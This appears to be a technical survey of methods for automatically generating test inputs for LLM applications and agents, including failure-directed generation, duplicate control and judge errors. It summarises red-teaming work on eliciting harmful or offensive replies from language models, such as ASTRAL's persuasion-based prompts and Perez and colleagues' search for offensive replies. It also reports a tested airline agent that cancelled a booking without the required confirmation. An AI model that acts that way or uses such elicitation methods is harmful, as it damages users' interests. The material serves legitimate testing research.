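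DeepEval has more stages and settings. It can start from documents, prepared passages, existing examples or nothing, according to DeepEval's *Golden Synthesizer*. It splits documents into passages and writes an input and an expected output from each one. Given a restaurant guide, it could write a request that one of the listed places satisfies and use that place's entry as the expected output. DeepEval's *Generate Goldens From Scratch* explains that a user starting from nothing has to describe the application's task, the situation and the format of the inputs, because the generator has no other information. Its example is an application that lets non-technical users query a database in plain English.

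The tool then has a model score each input from 0 to 1 for clarity and for whether a reader can understand it without further context. If the score is below 0.5, the tool tries again, up to three times by default, and keeps the best attempt even if it is still below the threshold. Next, it rewrites the input to make it more complex, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning. The user can change the threshold, the kinds of rewriting and the number of rewrites.

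The clarity filter may discard realistic requests that an assistant could misunderstand. For example, a driver might well say "somewhere nice, not too far", which would probably score badly because it is ambiguous. DeepEval advises users to inspect and edit the generated tests by hand where they can. Microsoft's *Generate a synthetic evaluation dataset (preview)* describes a similar service for agents that have no real users yet. The service works from the agent's instructions, a prompt or a reference document.

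None of the generation settings that promptfoo and DeepEval list accepts test results. A user could still direct these tools toward known failures by describing past failures in the free-text instructions or by supplying only failing inputs as examples.

### Covering combinations of features

Testers can control how inputs are spread by listing the features to combine, whereas free-text instructions leave that choice to the generator. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle et al., 2025) presents a tool that tests whether models give harmful replies. The tool combines three features: 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. One input might ask about drugs in slang and cite an expert in support. There are 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations, and the tool writes three inputs for each, or 1,260 in all.

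This guarantees that the generator attempts every combination, but each added feature multiplies the number of inputs. Adding a choice of ten languages would raise 1,260 inputs to 12,600. The 13 features that *STELLAR* uses for navigation requests allow 11,664,000 combinations, which would take 675 days to test at five seconds each.

Testers can reduce the number of combinations by covering only pairs of values. In a pairwise set, every category appears at least once with every style, every category with every persuasion technique, and every style with every technique. For ASTRAL's features, this takes 84 combinations instead of the 420 needed for full coverage. A pairwise set can miss a failure that requires three particular values together.

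Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL's prompts with the same number drawn at random from BeaverTails, a fixed collection. ASTRAL's prompts produced nearly twice as many unsafe replies. Coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the generator also had 20 example prompts for each category, all of which had already drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5. ASTRAL is therefore partly directed by known failures. Every version of the tool in the experiment used those examples, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from them and how much from the feature combinations.

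Llama 2 gave 54 unsafe replies, up from 21, when the generator could also search recent news, but the search had little effect on the three OpenAI models.

### Exploring a conversational agent first

Some failures can occur only partway through a conversation. For example, an airline's agent should ask for confirmation before it cancels a booking, and a tester can check this only after leading the agent to that point. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that tests for such failures using only the chat, without access to the agent's prompt or code.

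AgentEval begins with 12 conversations of up to six user messages each, or somewhat more for a complex banking agent. In the first, a model playing the user finds out what the agent can do. In the next two, it completes an ordinary task, and in the fourth it repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent behaves consistently. Before each remaining conversation, a planner reads the records so far and chooses something they don't yet cover well.

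A language model labels every reply in these records with the activity it represents, such as "request confirmation". A program then draws a graph in which an arrow links two activities whenever one directly followed the other. The generator goes through the activities a few at a time and writes tests that disturb the conversation at each one, up to 50 tests in total. In a test, the user might say "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation, or leave out a detail that the agent needs. In one test, the user asked to cancel a business-class trip and withdrew the request in the next message, but the agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking.

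AgentEval also writes tests that replay ordinary tasks from the exploratory conversations. Lin and colleagues compared these tests with lists of the behaviours each agent should support, which contained 145 behaviours in total. The tests covered 95% of the listed behaviours for the airline and retail agents, 87% for telecom and 72% for banking. The generator has little information about services that never came up during exploration, so a short exploration of a complicated agent leaves gaps in the tests.

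The planner learns from earlier conversations, but *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentEval chooses all its targets before it runs any test. So if the agent skips one confirmation, AgentEval can't use that result to decide to test other confirmations.

### Repeated inputs

A model that writes fifty tests may write the same test several times in different words. Lin and colleagues measured this by having another model group tests that check the same condition in the same task with the same kind of user action. They compared AgentEval with two simpler generators. One wrote tests from the conversation records alone, and the other also received a randomly chosen point in those conversations to disturb. The figures show the share of valid tests that were duplicates:

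| Agent under test | Records alone | Records and a random point | AgentEval, with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 26% | 35% | 7% |
| Retail | 22% | 33% | 10% |
| Telecom | 17% | 43% | 19% |
| Banking | 7% | 21% | 5% |

Giving the generator an explicit list of targets greatly reduced repetition for two of the four agents. It had less effect on the number of failures. Across the four agents, one round of testing with AgentEval produced an average of 8.6 failing runs that a manual check traced to a real fault. The random points produced 7.8, despite having by far the most duplicates, and the records alone produced 6.4. These numbers are small and vary between rounds, but they give little reason to expect more varied tests to find many more failures.

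Repetition can also build up over many separate calls to a model, because each call starts with no record of earlier outputs. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, called GPT-5 mini 200 times with the same prompt and asked for five items each time. They compared the items from the last 50 calls with those from the first 50, and counted an item as a near-duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an earlier item. The share of late items that were near-duplicates depended heavily on the subject, at 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

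Their remedy has three parts. The model estimates how obvious each idea is, and the program discards the obvious ones. The program also stores every accepted idea and rejects new ones that are too similar to those. Before each call, it rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas to avoid and neglected categories to fill. In repeated runs, this reduced near-duplicates from 5.6% to zero. The filter rejects whatever the measure would count as a duplicate, so that result is partly automatic. It also held, however, when they measured similarity with a second embedding model. The method cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidate ideas.

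Much like the reference set in ordinary ART, the stored ideas steer the generator away from everything it has already written. They don't record passes or failures, so the method is still undirected. A simpler way to limit repetition is to keep batches small and vary the topic. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a different system from STELLAR, produces about 2,500 test items per run from a list of 20 topics, with settings meant to avoid the repetition common in larger batches.

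Switching to another model may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined over 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported that single models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked the earlier paper's best-known example by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river.

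However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and they found that embeddings exaggerate repetition. Among pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% still had a similarity above 0.8, the earlier study's threshold for convergence. *STELLAR* discards test inputs as duplicates at the same threshold, though with a different embedding model, so it may discard distinct requests even when they differ in more than a number. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of the replies, and this takes a tester much less work than retraining a model.

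### Inputs unlike those of real users

A set of inputs can be varied and still fail to reflect how people talk. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The models behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong.

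A simulated driver would therefore tend to use a single message to ask for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. A person might say "I'm hungry", then "not pizza again", and complain when the assistant suggests a place that is closed. The simulated driver is less likely than a person to reveal that the assistant loses track of conditions given over several messages.

The choice of model also affects test results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a retail agent with simulated users and with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of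 Indian English and African American English.

They also revealed different patterns of failure from those that people encountered. A directed generator that starts from the simulated failures would look for similar failures, and could use its budget on problems that few real users have.

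## What would a generator that follows both rules do?

Once a first batch of tests has produced some passes and failures, a generator can use them to write the next inputs. Yoon and colleagues outline this idea in a single paragraph. Their selection method draws candidates from a pool, but they point out that a language model could write the candidates instead. Developers can steer such a model toward particular conditions, so a custom generator could produce inputs "dissimilar to passing ones but similar to failing ones". They expect this to make failures more likely and recommend it for future research. They don't give a formula, prompt or distance measure, or say what the generator should do when the two rules conflict.

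A short search of later work found no study that built and tested this exact generator. The same researchers' next system, Clotho, also selects inputs from a pool and models only the passing inputs. Yoon, Kim and colleagues suggest modelling the failing inputs as well, perhaps with one model for each kind of failure, but they leave that to future work too. Feldt's August 2025 talk, *LLMs in the Loop*, presented the selection results but no generator. For now, the best basis for predicting how such a generator would behave is the logic of the two rules and the results of systems that follow part of the proposal.

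### One round of testing

A generator that follows both rules could work like this:

1. Ask a language model for several candidates, say ten, and discard any that aren't valid.
2. Measure each candidate's distance to the nearest pass and to the nearest failure, and combine the two into a score.
3. Run the candidate with the highest score several times and let the oracle judge each output.
4. Work out the correctness ratio and add the input to the passes or to the failures.
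5. Go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.

The generator differs from selection from a pool only in the source of its candidates and the score. Yoon and colleagues allow any score that ranks a candidate higher when it adds more meaningful information to the tests already run.

### A score that combines two distances

The simplest way to combine the rules is to subtract one distance from the other. The formula below is an illustration and not part of Yoon and colleagues' proposal:

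S = dP − w × dF

Here dP is the distance to the nearest pass, dF is the distance to the nearest failure, and the weight w sets how much closeness to failures counts. With w = 1, S is the difference the robotics study used as a baseline for predicting failures.

Suppose the restaurant assistant has failed on two requests. One is "Any decent tacos round here? Nothing under four stars", which is unlike any request that passed. The other is "Find me an Italian place rated at least 4.5", which is very close to a pass, "Find me an Italian place rated at least 4". The generator offers three candidates, with invented distances:

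| Candidate | dP | dF | S with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Anywhere good for ramen? I won't go below four stars." | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| B: "Is anyone still serving breakfast to nine people and a dog?" | **0.8** | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| C: "Find me an Italian place rated at least 4.2." | 0.1 | **0.15** | −0.05 |

A generator that used only distance from passes would pick B, which is unlike anything tested so far. If it used only closeness to failures, it would pick C, although C is even closer to a pass. With the combined score, it picks A, which resembles the taco failure and no pass. In this example, A stays first for any weight w between about 0.3 and 10.

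Candidate D is "Any decent tacos around here? Nothing under four stars." It changes one word of a known failure, so its distances might be 0.55 and 0.02. Its score would then be 0.53, higher than A's, but the developer would learn almost nothing new from running it.

This is a general problem with the formula. For most distance measures, a direct route is never longer than a detour, so a candidate's distance to the nearest pass is at most its distance to a failure plus that failure's own distance to the nearest pass. If f is the failure nearest to candidate x, then:

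dP(x) ≤ dF(x) + dP(f), and therefore dP(x) − dF(x) ≤ dP(f)

The right-hand side is exactly what a copy of f would score. With w = 1 or more, no new input can score higher than a copy of the known failure that lies farthest from the passes. (Cosine distance sometimes breaks the detour rule, but the angle it comes from obeys it.)

The generator therefore needs a minimum distance from known failures. A minimum of 0.1 would exclude D and keep A. *STELLAR* uses a similarity cutoff of 0.8 to discard duplicates, which amounts to a minimum distance of 0.2 and would put A on the borderline.

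The inequality also shows how each result affects later tests. If A passes, it is a pass only 0.2 away from the taco failure, so candidates whose nearest failure is the taco one can score at most 0.2. If A fails, candidates near it can score up to 0.6, and testing moves a little farther from the passes.

How far a new input should be from old failures depends on what the tester wants to find. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing models, is meant to find varied, recurring failure modes within a fixed budget, and a near copy such as D doesn't help with that. Sorokin and colleagues reverse the second rule. Their search favours inputs that draw poor responses and are also far from an archive of earlier tests.

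### Predicting failure instead of measuring two distances

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, avoid near copies without setting a minimum distance. ProEval, a Google DeepMind system, fits a Gaussian process to the test results. This is a statistical model that predicts the result for a new input from the results for similar ones, and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. For an input x, let μ(x) be the predicted result, where 1 is a failure and 0 a success, and let σ(x) be the uncertainty. The value of testing x is then:

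value(x) = σ(x)² if μ(x) + β × σ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold λ defines a likely failure, and β sets how much an input's uncertainty helps it reach that threshold. Nearby failures raise μ and nearby passes lower it, so the prediction reflects both rules. Among the inputs that reach the threshold, the formula favours the most uncertain.

This rule would probably also pick A from the four candidates. D would reach the threshold, but its result is almost certain, so its value is low. C is near both a pass and a failure, which pull its prediction in opposite directions. B is far from all known passes and failures, so its prediction falls back to an overall average. With β at zero, B would reach the threshold only if the assistant usually fails.

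### Instructions, examples and filters

A tester could apply the two rules at different points. The easiest way is to state them in the generator's prompt: "The assistant handles plain requests well and fails when the driver only hints at the minimum rating. Write ten requests of the kind it fails on." How well this works depends on whether the tester has diagnosed the failures correctly. If the real cause is slang, all ten requests may miss it.

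Alternatively, the prompt can list requests with their results and ask for new ones that resemble the failures but not the passes. The generator then has to work out the pattern itself. Including passes helps because comparing a failure with a similar pass narrows down the cause. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) includes a method of this kind for describing failures. GPT-4o receives the questions a model got right and those it got wrong, and describes how the two groups differ. A simpler method shows GPT-4o only the questions the model got wrong.

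A generator that is shown examples may copy them too closely. One version of ProEval searches a pool for inputs that its statistical model predicts will fail, then prompts a generator to analyse what they have in common and write a harder one. Huang and colleagues report that the new inputs often keep the examples' subject, so problems about counting apples lead to more problems about counting apples. A later version chooses a topic separately and tells the generator to apply the pattern of failure to that topic.

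ProEval closely resembles the proposal, but its examples are mostly predicted failures rather than observed ones. Passes also affect only which examples it chooses, because the generator gets no instruction to avoid them. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval's inputs cause failures about two to five times as often as those from other methods that generate inputs with language models.

Several tools, including AdaTest, show a generator earlier failures. If the prompt also includes known passes to avoid, the task is different, because the model has to write inputs unlike some of the text it has just read. The literature search found no study that measures how well models do this.

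The nearest evidence comes from programming. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) gave models coding tasks with the tests visible in the prompt, which raised the number of correct programs. Explicitly restricting use of the tests did not significantly reduce the benefit. This suggests that material in a prompt still influences a model when the instructions forbid its use. But the visible tests helped the models solve their task, whereas staying close to a passing request doesn't help a generator with its task.

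Filtering by score doesn't rely on the generator to follow the rules, because a program enforces them after the generator has written its candidates. It also adds little compute to testing. If a tester runs each request five times and a judge model grades each reply, one test takes ten model calls. A single extra call can produce ten candidates, and calculating their distances takes very little compute.

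Some evidence supports leaving the choice to a formula. AdaT², a tool for testing conversational agents, builds each test from a statement about the agent's policy and an instruction for changing the test, and a formula picks the pair. When Lin and colleagues let a language model pick instead, the share of tests whose expected behaviour followed from the agent's own rules and code fell by 14 percentage points, from about 85%, for an airline agent. For a retail agent, the language model did as well as the formula. Each result comes from only three runs, and the choice was between existing statements and instructions, not finished requests.

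However, a filter can only choose from the candidates it receives, so if all ten are about tacos, the one it picks will be too. A tester could put labelled examples in the prompt to get better candidates, then use the score to reject any that break the rules.

### Starting without a known failure

The score has no value for dF until an input fails. The natural solution is to drop that term and use only the distance from passes. Clotho starts this way, with about ten hand-written inputs that work. But for the task of locating errors in code, Yoon, Kim and colleagues could not write ten inputs that their small models reliably handled, however simple they made them.

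A good application may take a long time to produce its first failure. Lin and colleagues used AdaT² to write 1,176 tests for four agents, and a human expert confirmed 12 failures among them. Nine came from the retail agent. The airline, banking and telecom agents each produced one failure in 300 tests. A tester of one of those three could run most of the 300 tests before finding a failure, and until then the second rule would have no effect.

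ProEval gets around this by training its statistical model on other models' results, so it can predict a new model's failures before testing it. This works only if the models have similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues used results from badly matched models to estimate a model's overall failure rate, the error grew by a factor of up to 100. They therefore group models by their pattern of results, and ProEval makes no estimate if the group contains fewer than three models.

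More simply, a developer could run the first batch with a weaker model behind the same prompt template, since weaker models usually fail more often. Clotho's mixed results with stand-in models suggest that some of the weaker model's failures would not recur in the real application.

### When labels are wrong

A wrong label does more harm in this loop than in an ordinary test report, because a false failure draws new tests to a place where nothing is wrong, and a false pass keeps them away from a real problem. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, a human agreed with 81% of the failures that the judge marked, and the judge caught 76% of the failures that the human found. With labels of that quality, about one in five known failures would be false, and about a quarter of the real failures would be labeled as passes.

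False failures make up a larger share of all reported failures when real ones are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs truly fail and the oracle catches them all, but it also wrongly rejects 2% of the other 980. That adds about 20 false failures, so about half of the failures the generator targets are false. Lin and colleagues found something similar in practice. An expert reviewed 33 valid tests from AdaT² and an earlier tool that had received failing verdicts, and confirmed that the agent was at fault in 18.

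For this reason AdaT² favours passing tests over failing ones. It gives an instruction a reward of 1 when the resulting test passes, 0.5 when the verdict is inconclusive and 0 when the test fails, because a failing verdict may come from a bad test or a mistaken judge. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises instructions that expose real faults. Even so, 10 of the 12 confirmed failures came from tests written with AdaT²'s instructions, and the other 2 came from plain tests of a single statement.

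The score S is especially sensitive to wrong labels because each distance depends only on the nearest input. Averaging over several neighbours would help, as would running a failing input a few more times before adding it to the failures. However, extra runs correct only labels that are wrong by chance, not those that are wrong because the judge misreads a certain kind of reply every time.

### Failures that sit beside passes

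Candidate C lost because the failure it resembles, the second Italian request, is next to a pass. The distance between the two is at most 0.25, so by the inequality, when w = 1, no candidate whose nearest failure is that request can score above 0.25. As long as other candidates score higher, the generator won't select any of them, even though an assistant that handles a minimum of 4 but not 4.5 may have a serious fault.

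In the extreme case, a pass and a failure have the same wording, so the distance between them is zero. The banking agent that Lin and colleagues tested is allowed to raise a card's daily cash limit only once in 24 hours. If it grants a first request and then an identical one an hour later, the first is a pass and the second is a failure. Comparing whole conversations would separate them in some cases, but not if the only difference is in the bank's records.

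Software testers have long looked for errors in such places. Boundary value analysis puts tests on and near the line between inputs that a program should treat differently, and some automated versions search for pairs of inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. By that standard, C is the most interesting of the three candidates. To test inputs like C, a generator that follows the two rules would need to reserve part of its budget for changing one detail of a request at a time.

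### Same topic, different cause

The taco request probably failed because the driver said "nothing under four stars" instead of giving a minimum rating. But an embedding may place it closest to other requests about tacos. "Find me a taco place rated at least 4" would then count as similar to the failure but would probably pass. "Sushi, but I'm not eating anywhere that's only got three stars" might fail for the same reason but look quite different.

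Results can correct some of this. Once the plain taco request passes, other plain taco requests score lower, but so do taco requests with an indirect rating, because the measure can't distinguish the two kinds. The pass is still useful as an example, because a generator given both requests with their labels is more likely to detect that the food is the same but the wording of the rating differs.

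ProEval can also judge similarity by results instead of text. If several other models have answered the same questions, two questions count as related when the same models tend to get both right or both wrong. Huang and colleagues found strong patterns of this kind in four sets of questions answered by five models. A newly written request has no such results, so a generator has to compare texts or pay to run the request on several models first.

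### Drifting toward nonsense

Unlike a pool of logged requests, a generator can produce text that no driver would send. If only distance from passes counts, a string of random words may rank above every sensible request, and the assistant will probably fail on it.

*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) tried to find text for points in embedding space that were far from existing texts. A search that built texts token by token reached these points only with what the paper calls "token soup", strings to which a language model assigns very low probability. When the search also had to keep the text fluent, it made almost no progress. Coherent text did exist, though, near 5 of the 20 distant targets in one of the two subject areas.

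In the same paper, a language model wrote texts and was told only how each one scored. After 44 attempts per target, the model failed even the control meant to show the method could work. This is a reason not to rely on the score as the generator's only feedback.

Measuring distance between the model's hidden states may not prevent the drift either. Yoon, Kim and colleagues mention early evidence that hostile inputs produce hidden states very far from those of normal passing inputs. A generator that maximised Clotho's surprise score could therefore produce attacks on the assistant instead of restaurant requests.

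The second rule helps to keep the generator from favoring strange inputs, provided that w is large enough. A candidate at the same distance R from every pass and every failure scores (1 − w) × R. If w is 0.5, this score rises with R, so stranger inputs still score higher. If w is 1, they score zero, and any candidate closer to a failure than to a pass scores higher. But this only works if the known failures are sensible requests. If a gibberish input gets past the validity check and fails, it joins the known failures, and the generator will start to produce more like it.

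## What happens when earlier failures are shown to the generator?

The easiest way to direct a generator toward known failures is to put some of them in its prompt. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that does this, more than two years before Yoon and colleagues' proposal. AdaTest used GPT-3, a model from 2020, as its generator. Ribeiro and Lundberg mostly used it to test classifiers, such as programs that label a review as positive, neutral or negative.

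### From seven tests to a hundred suggestions

A test in AdaTest is an input together with a statement of what the output should or shouldn't be. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test has a failure score, which rises as the application gets closer to the wrong answer. For a classifier, this can be the probability it assigns to the wrong label. Tests are filed under topics, such as negation or immigration, and a person works on one topic at a time:

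1. AdaTest chooses seven tests from the topic, favouring those with high failure scores, and lists them in a prompt with the highest-scoring tests toward the end.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with one more test. AdaTest repeats this to collect between 25 and 150 suggestions.
3. AdaTest runs all the suggestions through the application and sorts them by failure score.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them in the topic or in a new subtopic.
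5. The next round draws its seven tests from the enlarged topic.

The strongest failures come last in the prompt because the end of a prompt influences GPT-3 most. The prompt has no instructions, since Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a bare list worked better. They asked for one test at a time because the items in a long list tend to converge on one subject. These choices suited GPT-3 and may not suit newer models, which have more training in following instructions.

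If AdaTest always chose the seven highest scores, one very strong failure would appear in every prompt. It therefore adds random noise to the scores and penalises a random quarter of the tests so that it tends to skip them. It also lowers a test's score if its embedding is close to that of a test already chosen for the prompt.

AdaTest generates tests near known failures but doesn't steer away from known passes. When a topic has few failures, it adds passing tests to the prompt without an instruction to avoid them. Avoiding passes would have ruled out some of its best finds. For example, one commercial classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

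### Climbing from a pass to a failure

AdaTest can start without a known failure because its score also ranks the passes. One user, testing how a classifier handles negation, accepted these suggestions in order:

| Suggested sentence | Did the classifier choose "positive"? | Its probability for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | No | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | No | 0.28 |
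| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | Yes | 0.6 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | Yes | 0.94 |

All four sentences are negative, so the probability of "positive" should be near 0 every time. With three labels, "positive" can't have been the classifier's top label at 0.28, but it must have been at 0.6. By the last sentence, the classifier gives "positive" a probability near 1. The rise from 0 to 0.28 showed that the second sentence was a better example to build on than the first, although the classifier had not yet labeled either one positive.

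The 0.94 is the classifier's confidence in one answer, not a failure rate over repeated runs. An assistant that writes free text usually has no comparable figure for a whole reply. The correctness ratio could take its place, with a request accepted in four runs out of five ranking as more promising than one accepted in all five. But five runs give only a rough ranking, because a request that the assistant gets right 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time and then rank the same as one it always gets right.

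Tests written for one application can also be a starting point for testing another. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran tests developed against Microsoft's sentiment classifier on Google's. Google's classifier passed the existing immigration tests but failed some from one round of new suggestions, including "I am an immigrant myself", which it labelled as negative.

Known failures can also go out of date when a developer fixes them. In one experiment, Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a classifier on neutral sentences about immigration that it had wrongly labelled as negative. The retrained classifier then labelled almost everything about immigration as neutral, even "I oppose the Muslim ban". The inputs that had failed before all passed, so only a new round of generation could reveal this problem.

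### Five and ten times as many failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with two groups of users. The first group was ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. They looked for failures in a commercial sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, an older language model used to suggest the next word of a text. They used AdaTest and, for comparison, CheckList, a tool in which the user writes sentence templates and lists of words to fill them. Each person did eight eight-minute tasks, one for each combination of topic and tool, starting from four passing tests. The order of the tools was random.

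The second group was 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They tried to write acceptable political statements that a content-moderation system would wrongly flag as toxic. For each of two topics, they spent five minutes typing their own statements in an interface modelled on Dynabench, a platform where people try to fool a model by hand. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest.

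Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* gives the average number of failures that users found per minute:

| Users and topic | Comparison tool | With comparison tool | With AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, clearly positive sentences | CheckList | 0.3 | 2 |
| Experts, negated positive sentences | CheckList | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experts, stereotypes about Muslims | CheckList | 0.1 | 0.6 |
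| Experts, stereotypes about African Americans | CheckList | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Non-experts, political opinions | Dynabench-like interface | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The experts found about five times as many failures with AdaTest as without it, and the non-experts about ten times as many. The expert figures exclude invalid tests and near-duplicates. The non-experts always used AdaTest second, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, in which case the non-experts would still have found about four times as many failures with AdaTest.

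These are large effects, but AdaTest differs from the comparison tools in several ways: a language model writes the tests, a program runs and sorts them, the prompt favours earlier failures, and a person removes bad suggestions. The first two could produce a large gain by themselves. Suppose GPT-3 received seven tests picked at random from the topic, and 5% of its suggestions failed. A batch of 100 would contain five failures, and sorting would put them at the top of the screen. The user could collect all five by reading five sentences, without any steering toward earlier failures. Measuring the effect of steering would have required a version of AdaTest that ignored failure scores when choosing the seven examples, and neither study had one.

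The user's filtering also matters, because sorting by failure score brings tests with wrong expectations to the top too. The classifier reasonably labeled "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, but the sentence appeared among the failures because nothing in that topic was supposed to count as negative. If the user had kept it, the next prompt could have included it and led the generator to write more complaints like it.

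Users also differ in how well they judge what is valid. Six other participants were asked whether they could see themselves posting the statements the non-experts had found. They approved statements about twice as often when the original tester shared their political views as when the tester was role-playing a political opponent.

The studies measured failures found per minute of a person's time, but a developer of an LLM application also pays for every test. Running 100 sentences through a classifier costs little, while one round of 100 suggestions for the restaurant assistant would take 1,000 model calls, at ten calls per test. Ribeiro and Lundberg's comparisons don't show how many failures AdaTest finds per test run.

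### Asking for a kind of failure in words

A user of AdaTest can steer the generator only through the examples, and can't tell which features of those examples the new tests will share. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, a version with a box where the user can ask for tests in plain words. It also adds a "Not sure" label for outputs that are hard to judge, and a diagram showing how many tests have passed and failed in each topic.

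AdaTest++ also has five fill-in-the-blank prompts, which the researchers based on how six experts searched for failures. The experts often began with a failure and guessed its cause. One found that a classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. With one of the prompts, a user can turn such a guess into a pattern, such as "The employee gives their best effort but", and have the generator complete it in many ways. For the taco request that the restaurant assistant failed on, the pattern could be any food followed by a complaint about places with few stars, which would produce requests about sushi and ramen as well as tacos.

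Rastogi and colleagues gave AdaTest++ to six people from a technology company for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering program built on GPT-3. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute on average, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from the earlier AdaTest studies. The new tasks were broader, and nobody used the original AdaTest for comparison, so the study can't show whether the changes helped people find more failures.

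In Rastogi and colleagues' sentiment task, each person found 27.6 failures on average. Of these, 11.6 came from AdaTest's original method of writing tests similar to existing ones, about 10 from the ready-made prompts, and 5.6 from tests that people wrote themselves. In the question-answering task, the original method produced only 5 of 19.6 failures, while the ready-made prompts and the users' own tests produced 7.3 each. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions each method needed to produce these failures, so the counts don't show which was most efficient.

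Some users looked only for evidence that supported their guesses. Two who suspected that the question-answering program couldn't do simple arithmetic didn't save the arithmetic questions it got right. Another looked for bias by requesting sentences hostile to Mormons, but didn't request neutral ones, which could have shown whether the mention of Mormons was the cause. A generator that receives only failures also has no passing cases to compare them with.

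### Changing only the choice of examples

The best direct test of showing failing examples to the generator, with no human filter, is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues looked for questions that made a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. They first had a language model continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone", without giving it any example questions (zero-shot prompting). The model produced half a million questions, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies to be offensive.

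They then added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, which is called few-shot prompting. They chose the examples at random, but gave a higher chance to questions that had drawn offensive replies:

chance of choosing question x ∝ e^(r(x) / T)

Here r(x) is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the reply to x was offensive. T controls how strongly the choice favours failures. A question with a score of 1 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0 when T = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when T = 0.1.

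With T at 0.1, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, while the questions became only slightly less varied. Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the questions share more word sequences. It went from 42.3 to 44.3.

That comparison mixes two changes, because the second prompt has examples and the examples favour failures. A further experiment with a smaller generator separates them. The number of examples stayed at five while T changed:

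| Examples in the prompt | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Five, T = 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.1 |
| Five, T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Five, T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 24.2% | 32.8 |
| Five, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |

At T = 1 the examples are close to a random selection, and they raise the failure rate by about one percentage point, to 5.4%. Increasingly favouring failures when choosing examples more than doubles that rate, to 13.4%, with almost no change in Self-BLEU.

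The third column shows part of the reason. The questions became much ruder, and a rude question is more likely to get a rude reply. The generator had copied an obvious feature of the failures. With the larger generator, however, inoffensive questions also failed more often. From the figures that Perez and colleagues report, the rate rose from about 3.2% without examples to 5.6% with them, so the examples had also conveyed something less obvious than rudeness.

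The classifier used as the oracle was right about 85% of the time on a set of human-labelled conversations, so many of the apparent failures may be false alarms. Choosing examples by the classifier's score can also favour questions that lead to classification errors.

Perez and colleagues also tried training the generator on the failures instead of showing them in the prompt. After ordinary training on failing questions, 8.7% of replies were offensive, only slightly more than with the five examples, and the questions were less varied, with a Self-BLEU of 49.8. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for each failure it causes, raised the rate to over 40%. But the generator mostly reworded one successful question, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

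### Newer experiments with feedback

The chatbot and generators in that study are several generations old. Among newer systems, ProEval has the most suitable control. Huang and colleagues compare the version that shows its generator likely failures with one that uses the same prompt but picks the example questions at random, so any difference must come from the examples. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them, with 100 tests in each of ten runs.

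ProEval's two- to fivefold advantage is over LLM-based generators in general, some of which receive no examples, so it doesn't measure the effect of failing examples alone. A tester who has confirmed failures instead of predicted ones might also get better results.

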